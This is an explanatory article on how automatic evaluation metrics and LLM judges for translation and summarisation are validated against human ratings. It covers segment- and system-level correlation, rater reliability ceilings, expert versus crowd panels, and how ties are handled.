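# Checking automatic judges against human ratings: agreement on single outputs and agreement on whole systems

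## What is compared when a judge is tested against people

Human ratings are the accepted standard for judging the output of translation programs, summarisers and chatbots. Collecting them is slow and costs money, so most evaluation uses automatic judges, which are programs that score an output or choose between two. A judge is useful only to the extent that its scores agree with the ones people would give. To test this, researchers have people rate a sample of outputs, run the judge on the same sample, and measure how well the two sets of scores agree. This is called meta-evaluation.

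A *system* is the model or program being evaluated. A *segment* is one input, such as a sentence, a paragraph, a document to summarise or a chat request, together with the outputs that the systems produced for it. Researchers can measure a judge's agreement with human ratings at the segment level, output by output, or at the system level, using each system's overall score. The same judge can do well at one level and badly at the other.

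### Three kinds of judge

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) illustrate the scoring task in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* with an Italian sentence that means "We don't speak Italian". The translation being scored is "I don't speak Spanish!", and its example score is 25%. Different kinds of automatic judge compute such scores in different ways.

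String-overlap metrics compare the output with a correct answer written in advance. The best known, BLEU, measures what share of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the human translation, and lowers the score if the output is too short. The bad translation above gets credit for "don't speak", and "Spanish" counts as a mismatch no worse than a harmless synonym. A similar metric, chrF, counts matching sequences of characters instead of words.

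Learned metrics are neural models trained on human ratings to predict the rating a person would give. COMET-22 takes the source sentence, the translation being scored and a human translation, converts each into a vector of numbers with a multilingual language model, and computes a score from the three vectors. Its training data are mostly ratings people gave to translations between 2017 and 2019.

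The third kind, the LLM judge, is a large language model prompted to give a score or a choice. It needs no training on ratings. Lavie and colleagues sent one templated prompt to twelve general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1, with no worked examples and no fine-tuning. More recent judges produce more than a number. TransRubric, which Tencent's Hunyuan Team (2026) released with *Hy-MT3*, has a language model check a translation against a rubric and list each error with its type and severity before giving a score from 0 to 100.

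These kinds of judge overlap. MetricX-25, a learned metric, starts from Google's language model Gemma 3 and is trained further on human ratings. BERTScore, like BLEU, compares the output with a human translation, but it matches words by the similarity of their vectors rather than their spelling. It was not trained on human ratings.

A separate distinction is whether the judge uses a *reference*, which is a trusted answer, usually written by a human. A *reference-based* judge compares the output with the reference, while a *reference-free* judge sees only the input and the output. In translation, the older name for reference-free judging is quality estimation. BLEU requires a reference, but learned metrics come in both forms. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) pairs COMET with the reference-free CometKiwi, and MetricX with the reference-free MetricX QE.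 An LLM judge can use a reference if the prompt includes one. Once a translation service or chatbot is in live use, there is normally no reference, so only reference-free scoring is possible.

References also vary in quality. For the 2025 tests, professional translators wrote them from scratch in 14 of 16 language pairs. A year later the organisers switched to machine translations that people had corrected, or that software had generated and selected. Errors in a reference can distort the scores of a judge that uses it, so the judge's measured agreement with people partly reflects the reference's quality.

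### The table of scores

N systems each receive the same M segments, and both people and the judge score every output. Y_ij is the human score of system i's output on segment j, and F_ij is the judge's score of the same output. The human scores and the judge's scores form two tables, each with one row per system and one column per segment. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes the translation tests in these terms, and the layout suits any task in which several systems answer the same inputs.

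Here is an invented case with three systems and four segments. Each cell shows the human score, then the judge's score, both out of 100.

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 / 70 | 70 / 80 | 80 / 65 | 60 / 85 | 75 / 75 |
| System B | 80 / 75 | 75 / 65 | 60 / 70 | 65 / 70 | 70 / 70 |
| System C | 60 / 65 | 65 / 70 | 70 / 75 | 45 / 50 | 60 / 65 |

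System-level agreement uses only the last column. A ranks first, B second and C third in both the human averages and the judge's averages, so the judge looks excellent by this measure.

Segment-level agreement uses the twelve cells. In the column for segment 3, people scored A's output highest and B's lowest, while the judge scored C's highest and A's lowest. Each column allows three comparisons (A with B, A with C, B with C), or twelve in all, and the judge agrees with the human scores on six. On all four segments, it reverses the human ranking of A and B, yet its averages place A above B by five points, the same margin as the human averages.

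For most judges, a system's score is the mean of its row. When computed correctly, however, BLEU and chrF pool their counts of matching sequences over the whole test set before calculating a score, and the result differs from the mean of the segment scores. Lavie and colleagues used the mean for every judge in their main system-level statistic to save computation, though they call this technically incorrect for BLEU and chrF.

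### Four measures of agreement

A statistic that measures agreement between a judge and humans is called a meta-metric. Four are common in the literature. Each can be computed on cells or on row averages, so a reported "correlation of 0.8 with human ratings" is incomplete without the level.

**Pearson correlation** measures how close the two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line:

r = covariance(F, Y) / (standard deviation of F × standard deviation of Y)

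Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on units, so a judge can score from 0 to 1 where people score from 0 to 100. In the invented table, r is 0.98 on the three row averages and 0.32 on the twelve cells. Pearson takes the size of differences into account, which makes it sensitive to extreme values. When Deutsch and colleagues added a single far-off point to a small made-up data set, Pearson was 0.99, while Kendall's tau, the next measure on the list, was 0.82.

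**Kendall's tau** ignores size and looks only at order. Take pairs of outputs, or pairs of systems, and count the pairs that judge and humans put in the same order (C, for concordant) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D, for discordant). With no tied scores,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau also runs from −1 to 1. For the twelve comparisons within columns it is (6 − 6) / 12 = 0, and for the three pairs of row averages it is 1. Tau and Pearson can rank two judges differently. In another made-up example from Deutsch and colleagues, one judge's scores are noisy but follow a straight line overall, giving a Pearson of 0.94 and a tau of 0.78. The other judge's scores are in perfect order but follow a curve, giving a Pearson of 0.71 and a tau of 1.00. Real ratings contain many ties, because people often find two translations equally good, and tau has several variants that treat ties differently.

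**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs that the judge orders as people do. Without ties, it equals C / (C + D), or (1 + τ) / 2, so it carries the same information as tau but is easier to read. The judge above scores 100% on systems and 50% on outputs, where 50% is the accuracy expected from random guessing.

**Cohen's kappa** suits judges that return a verdict, such as "acceptable" or "first answer better", and not a number. It corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

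κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts, and p_e is the share expected if each rater kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Suppose people find 90% of outputs acceptable and a useless judge approves everything. Raw agreement and p_e are both 90%, so kappa is zero. In the invented table, people prefer the alphabetically earlier system in nine of the twelve comparisons and the judge does so in seven, so p_e is 54%. The observed agreement of 50% gives a kappa of −0.09.

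Adding twenty points to every score the judge gives would not change Pearson, tau or pairwise accuracy, so none of the three shows whether the judge's scores are all too high or too low by the same amount. Such an offset does no harm to a user who only wants to compare outputs, but it matters to one who plans to publish everything that scores above 80.

### Who runs the tests

Translation researchers have done this longest and most systematically. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition for automatic judges. WMT (2026) offers entrants the human judgements from its earlier rounds, going back to 2008, as training material.

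In each round, a sister competition for translation systems supplies the outputs, and people rate them. Teams run their judges on the same outputs and submit the scores. The organisers add well-known metrics as baselines and compute agreement on single outputs and on whole systems. The 2025 round covered 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems for each, and 48 judges. Twenty systems give 190 pairs of systems to put in order for each language pair. Until 2024, WMT ran separate competitions for metrics and for quality estimation. The 2025 round merged them, so judges with and without references now appear in one ranking.

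The most recent round ended with the conference in Budapest in October 2026. The task overview (WMT, 2026) lists 21 language pairs, eight of which were priorities for teams that could not run them all. Entrants had to submit by 2 August, and the organisers did not expect the human ratings to be complete until around September, so nobody could tune a judge to those ratings. This makes the resulting agreement figures more credible than those that developers measure for their own judges on old, public ratings. The planned baselines show how varied judges have become, with BLEU and chrF listed alongside COMET-22, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

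The evaluation of chat models is more recent, and its human evidence usually consists of votes. A visitor to a site such as Chatbot Arena types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. To test an LLM judge, researchers show it the same pairs and count how often it picks the same answer, or they compare its ranking of the models with the ranking from the votes. In the notation of the table, a vote gives only the sign of Y_ij − Y_kj, for two systems i and k on one request j. Nearly all the other cells in that column stay empty, because people don't read every model's answer to the same request. A model's overall standing therefore has to come from its share of wins, or from a rating that a statistical model fits to the votes, rather than from a row average.

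### Two questions a user may have

People usually use an automatic judge to compare either individual outputs or whole systems. A translation service that generates several candidates and shows the customer the best one needs to compare individual outputs, thousands of times a day. A company choosing between two models, or a researcher reporting that a new method improves on an old one, cares about quality over a whole test set, where an occasional wrong score does no harm.

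IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a competition for automatic judges of translated speech, uses a form of Kendall's tau to measure how well a judge selects the best translation of a single source. It uses a separate system-level accuracy to measure how well the judge ranks the participating systems.

A judge can do well on one question and badly on the other. The judge in the invented table ranks the systems perfectly but is no better than chance at choosing between outputs. The reverse can also happen. A second judge might copy the human scores in eleven of the twelve cells but give system A's output on segment 1 a score of 10 instead of 90, perhaps because of its formatting. This judge still orders ten of the twelve output pairs correctly, or 83%. But A's average drops from 75 to 55, which moves the best system to last place, and the judge orders only one of the three system pairs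 correctly.

Real judges show the same gap. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites results for translation into English in which BLEU's correlation with human scores was above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments. We should expect part of that gap with any judge, because averaging over segments reduces random errors, though it does not reduce errors that consistently favour one system, however many segments the test set contains.

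## Choosing the human ratings and finding their limits

Anyone who validates a judge must first choose who will rate the outputs, what to ask the raters, and how many ratings to collect for each output. These choices limit how high any judge can score and can change which judge looks best.

### How people rate outputs

In *direct assessment*, a rater reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. According to *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), raters in the first WMT rounds, in 2006 and 2007, scored meaning and fluency separately. From 2008 they ranked competing outputs, until direct assessment replaced the rankings in 2017. Direct assessment is fast and doesn't require trained specialists, but scores vary widely from rater to rater and don't show what the rater disliked.

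In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a formula calculates the score from the errors a trained professional marks in the translation, so the rater doesn't choose the score directly. The rater gives each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) counted 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. A translation with one mistranslated phrase (major) and two clumsy ones (minor) gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and lower scores are better. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems.

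Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM can cost up to ten times as much per segment as direct assessment. MQM scores grow with text length, since a long text has room for more errors than a short one of the same quality. Professionals also don't agree closely on where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares rounds of human MQM annotation and finds an overlap between marked passages of at most 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical marks.

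Kocmi and colleagues proposed *error span annotation* (ESA), which combines the two methods. The rater marks errors as major or minor, without categories, and then gives a score from 0 to 100 while looking at the marks. In one example, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used a verb for entering data instead of entering a place, and the rater gave it 70. ESA raters took a median of 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 for MQM raters.

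In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) put several translations of the same text on one screen. The rater marks and scores each one in steps of five points, using a written description of each band. A score between 45 and 60, for example, means the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision. In a test on English–Japanese translation, showing three outputs at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds. It also reduced the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. A stronger neighbouring translation lowered a score by only about half a point. WMT26 (2026) adopted this protocol, with three outputs per screen, for the official human scores in its competition for judges.

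Researchers who study summaries more often use *Likert ratings*, which are whole numbers on a short scale. The best-known collection is *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which was built from 100 news articles. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the facts in the article, fluency of the individual sentences, and relevance, so a judge can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Raters also find it hard to keep the four criteria apart. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, tried the same four, found almost no agreement between raters, and kept only coherence and consistency.

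For chat models, the usual human rating is one visitor's vote between two answers, which does not show whether either answer was good. The reliability of these votes is also hard to measure, because without repeated votes on the same pair of answers, nobody can tell how often a second visitor would have chosen differently. Narayanan (2026) checked 13 public resources for validating judges in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, and Chatbot Arena was among those without at least three raters per item.

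### Reliability and the highest possible correlation

Think of each rating as the output's true quality plus an error particular to the rater. "True quality" here means only the average score that a very large group of similar raters would give. The *reliability* of a panel of k raters is the share of the variance in its average scores that comes from real differences between outputs:

R = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of rater error / k)

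R is also the correlation to expect between this panel's averages and those of a second, similar panel that rates the same outputs.

Even a perfect judge, which returned the true quality of every output, would have a correlation below 1 with the panel, because the panel's averages contain error. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the ceiling on this correlation, which is the square root of R. The ceiling is higher than R because R, the correlation between two panels, is lowered by errors in both, while a perfect judge's correlation is lowered by the errors of only one panel.

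For coherence in SummEval, Narayanan found a correlation of 0.559 between the scores of single experts. For a panel of three, that gives

R = 3 × 0.559 / (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 0.792

and a ceiling of √0.792 = 0.89. A judge that reaches 0.80 against this panel is much closer to the best possible result than the figure suggests. With only one expert per summary, the ceiling would be √0.559, or about 0.75. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the same dependence on the number of votes per item, and concludes that a judge close to the bound probably has little room for real improvement.

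The ceiling helps show whether a low correlation comes from the program or from the human ratings. Cumlin applied it to DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of recorded speech. Over a whole test set, the program's correlation with listeners was 0.87, and the ceiling was 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.39. The listeners' ratings explain part of that drop, because the ceiling for those clips was only 0.70, but the program still fell far short of it. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each to estimate the ceiling.

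Some papers report a different figure under a similar name. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models on 20 sets of human judgements. For several of the sets they give an "upper bound", the average agreement between one rater and the pooled ratings of all. A judge can exceed this bound because a single rater's errors lower it. On a set of generated recipes, GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.78 where the bound was 0.65, so it predicted the pooled ratings better than a typical single rater did. This does not mean that it exceeded the ceiling in Cumlin's sense.

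The ceiling also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters overlook the same kind of mistake, the formula counts their shared error as true quality. High reliability therefore shows only that the raters agree with one another, and their ratings may still be wrong.

### Why averaging helps with systems but not with single outputs

At the system level, a large test set can make up for noisy raters. If a rater's errors have a standard deviation of 16 points and are independent across segments, the error in a system's average over M segments has a standard deviation of 16/√M, which is 1.6 points for 100 segments and 0.8 for 400.

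At the segment level, each output's human score still has an error of 16 points, however many other outputs the test includes. More segments make the measured correlation more precise, but only more ratings of the same output, or more careful ones, can raise its ceiling.

Sets of human ratings can agree closely on how to rank systems but less on single outputs. Kocmi and colleagues compared several protocols with WMT's own MQM scores for the same English–German translations. On single segments, Kendall's tau was between 0.19 and 0.25 for every protocol. Yet both ESA and a fresh round of MQM put 94.9% of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as WMT's scores. Freitag and colleagues found a smaller gap between two groups of professional translators, one using MQM and the other a scale from 0 to 6. The groups mostly agreed on the ranking of systems, while tau on segments was about 0.5. In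 summarisation, Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which inconsistent raters hardly affected the ranking of systems but made the ranking of individual summaries unstable.

The number of ratings needed for a stable system ranking depends on the material. Freitag and colleagues resampled their data and estimated that reaching an expected tau of 0.9 with the full data set would take 951 MQM ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. For a fixed budget, rating three consecutive sentences from many documents worked better than rating long stretches of a few. It also helped to rate the same sentences for every system and to use the same raters for those sentences where possible.

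A validator who can afford 1,200 ratings per system therefore has to decide whether the judge is meant to rank systems or score individual outputs. To test how it ranks systems, one rating on each of 1,200 segments is usually better. To test it on individual outputs, three ratings on each of 400 segments give a higher ceiling and make it possible to estimate that ceiling. Even for systems, large differences in average score become clear with fewer ratings than small ones. In Zouhar and colleagues' test with three outputs per screen, the system averages ran from 64.5 to 83.2, but the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart.

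### A steady judge can still be inaccurate

Because human scores are noisy, developers sometimes present a judge's consistency as an advantage over people. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* compares its rubric-based judge, TransRubric, with ten professional annotators who had majored in English. Each annotator scored 651 translations once, three for each of 217 Chinese or English source texts, and the judge scored each translation ten times. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points for the annotators and 3.3 for the judge.

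The two figures measure slightly different things. The spread among ten people includes differences in strictness and taste, while the spread among ten runs of one program is more like that of one person scoring the same text ten times. In Zouhar and colleagues' three-output setting, two scores from the same rater differed by 10.5 points on average, against 17 for two different raters. People are probably still less consistent than the judge, but by a smaller margin than the two figures suggest. A small spread also doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a program that gave every translation 80 would have no spread.

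The Tencent team also measured accuracy, meaning how often a rater agreed with a gold standard about which of two translations of the same source was better. Over 651 pairs, the judge was right 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and the best three scored between 60.1% and 61.3%. The sampling error is around two percentage points, too large to settle the order of the judge and those three.

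Translation experts produced the gold scores by revising the ten annotators' scores and averaging the results. The team acknowledges that this may favour the annotators, because the gold scores are partly based on their own. The judge might therefore rank higher among them if the gold scores were independent. In either case, the judge's consistency across its ten runs is weak evidence of accuracy, because an error repeated in every run does not increase the spread.

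### Two panels and one set of summaries

SummEval lets researchers test the same judge against two groups of people. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems produced for 100 articles. Both groups had the same instructions. Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each group and found that the correlation between the two sets of averages was close to zero.

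Narayanan examined how this affects the validation of an LLM judge. Six versions of the language model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, served as judges, and each scored all the summaries on the four criteria. The table gives the results for the largest version, with ranges covering the four criteria.

| | Three experts | Five crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the judge with the panel's average | 0.43–0.61 | 0.03–0.07 |
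| Correlation of one member with the rest of the panel | 0.60–0.93 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Reliability of the panel's average (coherence) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Share of variance due to the system (mean of four criteria) | 0.27 | 0.01 |

This judge is fairly good when measured against the experts but looks useless when measured against the crowdworkers. A stronger model does not close the gap. From the smallest judge to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never went above 0.053. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

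Rater noise can't explain why the judge's correlation with the crowd's coherence ratings was only 0.03. The crowd's reliability of 0.83 allows a correlation of up to 0.91, and dividing by that ceiling, the standard correction for noise, still gives 0.03. The crowdworkers agreed with one another, but they were rating something different from what the experts rated.

The last row of the table helps to show what was missing. In the notation of the table of scores, where Y_ij is the human score of system i on segment j, the share of variance due to the system is

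η² = M × Σ_i (Ȳ_i − Ȳ)² / Σ_ij (Y_ij − Ȳ)²

Here Ȳ_i is the average score for system i and Ȳ is the average of all scores. η² is 0 if all systems have the same average and 1 if scores differ between systems but not within them. Randomly shuffling the system labels would give an η² of about 0.009 (15/1599) on average. The crowd's η² of 0.010 is about the same, so its system averages contain no usable ranking against which to test a judge. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) supports this with its finding that, on relevance, SummEval's experts agreed far more closely with one another about the order of the systems than its crowdworkers did.

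This check needs only the human ratings, so a validator can run it before running any judge. The result needs comparing with the level expected by chance, because even a small η² can support a ranking if the test set is large. Passing shows that the raters distinguish between systems, but not that they prefer the better ones.

The article being summarized accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Narayanan concludes that the crowdworkers responded to properties that all 16 summaries of an article shared. Attaching ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article would produce a similar pattern, and none of the paper's controls tests for that.

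Narayanan does not claim to know the cause, and the panels differed in more than expertise. After a first round, the experts revisited scores that were more than two points away from a colleague's, and they could see the others' scores. This raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for any number of raters on which 1 is perfect agreement. The crowdworkers had only one round and could not see each other's scores. The second round also made the experts' errors no longer independent, so their reliability of 0.79 and the resulting ceiling of 0.89 are probably too high.

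The study also covers only one data set, one family of judges and one prompt template. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of judges, running 17 open models from several developers on the same summaries. They used a statistical model to separate the quality of a summary from the strictness of its raters. For judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation with human quality estimates was 0.41 using the full human panel and 0.69 using only the experts.

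In Bavaresco and colleagues' collection of data sets, by contrast, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings. They speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up. But the expert and non-expert ratings came largely from different tasks, which could partly explain the difference. SummEval is a cleaner test because both groups rated the same items, but it is only one data set. These results don't justify assuming that automatic judges generally agree more with experts.

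### Experts and crowds in translation

Translation researchers had met the same problem earlier. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-rate outputs from WMT's 2020 round with MQM and compared the results with the official scores. For Chinese–English, the professionals ranked both human translations above all eight machine systems. The official crowdworker ratings covered one of those human translations and ranked it last. The two sets of system scores were negatively correlated.

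The crowdworkers had compared each output with a reference, while the professionals worked from the source text, so the protocol may account for part of the difference. In a second comparison, Freitag and colleagues had both groups use the same 0-to-6 scale. The professionals again ranked the two Chinese–English human translations first and second, but the crowdworkers ranked a machine system first and one of the human translations seventh out of ten. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers favour literal translations because they are easier to check.

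The choice of raters also affected the evaluation of automatic judges, whose ranking changed completely when MQM replaced the official human scores as the standard. Almost all of the judges agreed with the MQM ranking of systems better than the official scores did.

Experts' ratings also vary, so a rater's job title alone guarantees little. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) repeated WMT's ESA ratings for English–Russian with their own evaluators, who spent a median of 2.5 minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's. The new evaluators marked 3.3 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 in WMT's ratings. WMT's scores separated the eight systems into only two groups of statistically distinct quality, while the new scores separated them into six. These finer distinctions may not be correct, and most of the team works at Yandex,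 whose system was among the eight. But Kocmi and colleagues had seen a similar gap with MQM, in the opposite direction, when their annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment and WMT's had marked 3.4. Two sets of ratings with the same protocol name can therefore set very different standards for a judge.

### What a pooled label hides

Most validations reduce the ratings of an output to one number, their mean or median, and treat this *pooled label* as the correct answer. Suppose six raters score an output on a scale from 0 to 4, and three give it 0 while three give it 4. The pooled label is 2, so a judge that returns 2 is counted as exactly right, although it agrees with none of the raters.

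*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often raters disagreed in three software engineering data sets. Six people rated 400 commit messages (programmers' notes about a change to code) on how well each described the change and how well it explained the reason for it. All six agreed on only 8.5% of messages when rating the description and 21% when rating the explanation. On nearly half of the messages, their scores were at least two points apart. Across the three data sets, more than a third of the items fell short of high consensus on every criterion.

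He and colleagues show how the usual calculation can create the common impression that LLM judges do better than people on disputed items. It compares the judge with the median human rating but compares human raters with one another. A median is less noisy than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with. When He and colleagues instead compared each rater with the median of the other raters, the judge that each original study had reported as its best was below the human level overall. GPT-4's apparent lead in rating how well disputed commit messages explained a change also shrank.

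Selecting items because the raters disagreed on them adds a second distortion, since it guarantees low agreement among those raters without forcing down the judge's score. To measure the effect, He and colleagues held out one human rater at a time, used the others to pick the disputed items, and treated the held-out rater as the judge. On code summaries, the held-out rater showed the same kind of advantage over the panel that GPT-4-turbo had shown in judging whether the content was adequate.

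He and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement separately for items with high, partial and low consensus, alongside the matching figure for human raters on the same items. This requires individual ratings, which many published data sets lack. Of the 13 resources in Narayanan's audit, only SummEval allowed two groups of raters to be compared on single items. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of ratings for chat answers, keep only the ratings from the three annotators, of up to five, who agreed most. This makes the ratings look more reliable than they were.

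## Measuring agreement on individual outputs

Once people and the judge have scored the same outputs, the validator can compare the two sets of scores at the segment level in several ways. The same judge can rank near the top under one method and near the bottom under another. The result depends on which outputs the validator compares with each other, how ties count, and whether large differences in quality count for more than small ones.

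### Which outputs to compare

Deutsch and colleagues distinguish three ways to group the N × M cells. Any measure of agreement, such as Pearson or Kendall's tau, works with each.

- **Pooled:** one correlation over all N × M cells, whatever the input or system.
- **Within inputs:** one correlation for each input, over its N outputs, then the average over the M inputs.
- **Within systems:** one correlation for each system, over its M outputs, then the average over the N systems.

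Papers use confusing names for the within-input and within-system versions. Deutsch and colleagues call the within-input version "group-by-item", while *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses "item level" for the within-system version.

The choice matters because some inputs are harder than others. In the invented example below, the judge ignores the outputs and only estimates how hard the input is. Each cell shows the human score, then the judge's.

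| | Easy input | Medium input | Hard input |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 / 90 | 75 / 70 | 50 / 45 |
| System B | 90 / 90 | 70 / 70 | 45 / 45 |
| System C | 85 / 90 | 65 / 70 | 40 / 45 |

Pooling the nine cells gives a Pearson correlation of 0.98, and the within-system correlation is 1.00. But the judge gives all three outputs for each input the same score, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The within-input correlation is undefined, and zero is a sensible value to give it. If the judge scored every output of system A two points lower and every output of system C two points higher, it would rank the outputs backwards on every input, yet the pooled correlation would still be 0.95.

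When WMT's raters ranked translations of the same sentence, the organisers could compare only those translations with each other. Direct assessment let them compare translations of different sentences too. They pooled the scores in 2021, used all three groupings in 2022, and pooled the scores again to compute Pearson correlation in 2023.

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested the effect of this choice with *sentinel metrics*, judges deliberately denied information they need to score translations properly. They trained three on WMT's human ratings from 2017 to 2022, giving one only the source sentence, one only the reference, and one only the translation. The source-only sentinel isn't given the translation it scores, so it can only learn which kinds of source sentence tend to get low ratings. The translation-only sentinel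 can detect clumsy or ungrammatical text but can't check its meaning against the source.

They then entered the sentinels in the 2023 WMT competition. The table gives segment-level Pearson correlations for Chinese–English. XCOMET-Ensemble is a learned metric, and GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to annotate errors in the style of MQM.

| | Pooled | Within inputs | Within systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 | 0.610 |
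| Translation-only sentinel | 0.580 | 0.201 | 0.578 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.561 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 | 0.345 |
| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.208 | 0.093 |

The source-only sentinel ranked fourth when scores were pooled across inputs, ahead of COMET and GEMBA-MQM. When scores were compared within each input, the sentinel fell to last place and GEMBA-MQM rose from seventh to joint first. Perrella and colleagues suggest that GEMBA-MQM rose because its underlying model, GPT-4, wasn't fine-tuned on these ratings and so had less chance to learn the shortcuts that the sentinels rely on. Pooling therefore favours judges trained on human ratings over LLM judges and string-overlap metrics.

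The trained judges may be using the same shortcuts. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's scores (0.75) than with the human scores (0.65). Some of that similarity is expected, since both are neural models trained on largely the same data. But XCOMET-Ensemble also almost never gave a score above 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although people rated many of those translations as perfect or nearly perfect.

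Comparing within inputs has drawbacks too. Each correlation has only one point per system, often fewer than 20 in total, so fewer differences between judges are statistically significant. Within-input comparison also doesn't test how well a judge compares translations of different texts, which many users need. For example, a publisher with one translation of each document has to know which documents need a human editor. Perrella and colleagues accept that meta-evaluation should cover this ability and leave a fairer test of it to later work. Until there is one, a validator can report the pooled correlation next to that of a baseline that sees only the source text, which could reach 0.54 on the Chinese–English data.

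### Giving credit for ties

In WMT's 2022 English–German data, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal MQM scores, usually because neither translation had a marked error. Deutsch and colleagues found that the automatic judge COMET-22, which gives scores with many decimal places, tied 1.3% of these pairs. GEMBA-GPT-4, which asks GPT-4 for a score and mostly gets one of a few round numbers, tied 70%.

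Kendall's tau was not designed to reward correct ties. C and D are again the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, T_m the number tied only in the judge's scores, and T_hm the number tied in both. The most common version of tau is

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m))

T_hm does not appear in the formula, so an LLM judge gets no credit for giving two flawless translations the same score. An older version, which WMT used for most of the 2010s, ignores pairs that people tied and counts every other tie by the judge as a mistake. By that measure, GEMBA-GPT-4 came 15th of 18 on the English–German data, and MaTESe, a learned metric that marks errors and so also produces many ties, came 16th. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its tau from −0.46 to about 0.15 without adding any information.

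τ_b can also err in the other direction. It is undefined for any input where all the judge's scores are equal, and WMT's practice was to leave such inputs out of the average. Outputs of similar quality are the hardest to rank and the likeliest to get equal scores, so a judge with coarse scores can escape many of the difficult inputs. MaTESe came second on τ_b, ahead of the learned metric Metric-X, but its average covered 773 inputs and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 inputs, Metric-X was ahead by 0.296 to 0.281. Deutsch and colleagues also found that rounding Metric-X's scores to a few levels raised its τ_b by a large margin, so a developer could have used this trick to climb the ranking.

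Their alternative is pairwise accuracy with credit for ties:

acc_eq = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

Accuracy divides by the total number of pairs, so no input drops out. In one of their made-up examples, people give six outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One judge gives the same scores but swaps the last two, which gets 14 of the 15 pairs right. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets the nine untied pairs right and all six ties wrong. τ_b is nearly the same for both judges, at 0.78 and 0.77, but accuracy is 93% for the first and 60% for the second.

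Used alone, this accuracy would penalize judges with fine-grained scores, which almost never produce an exact tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add *tie calibration*, which treats two of the judge's scores as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. Suppose people give three translations MQM scores of 0, 0 and −5 (with errors counted as negative points), and the judge gives them 0.81, 0.80 and 0.60. The judge correctly ranks the third translation below the other two but prefers the first to the second, which people rated equally, so it gets two of three pairs right. With ε = 0.05, the first two translations tie and all three pairs are right, but with ε = 0.30, all three translations tie and only one pair is right. The algorithm tries every difference between two scores in the data as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

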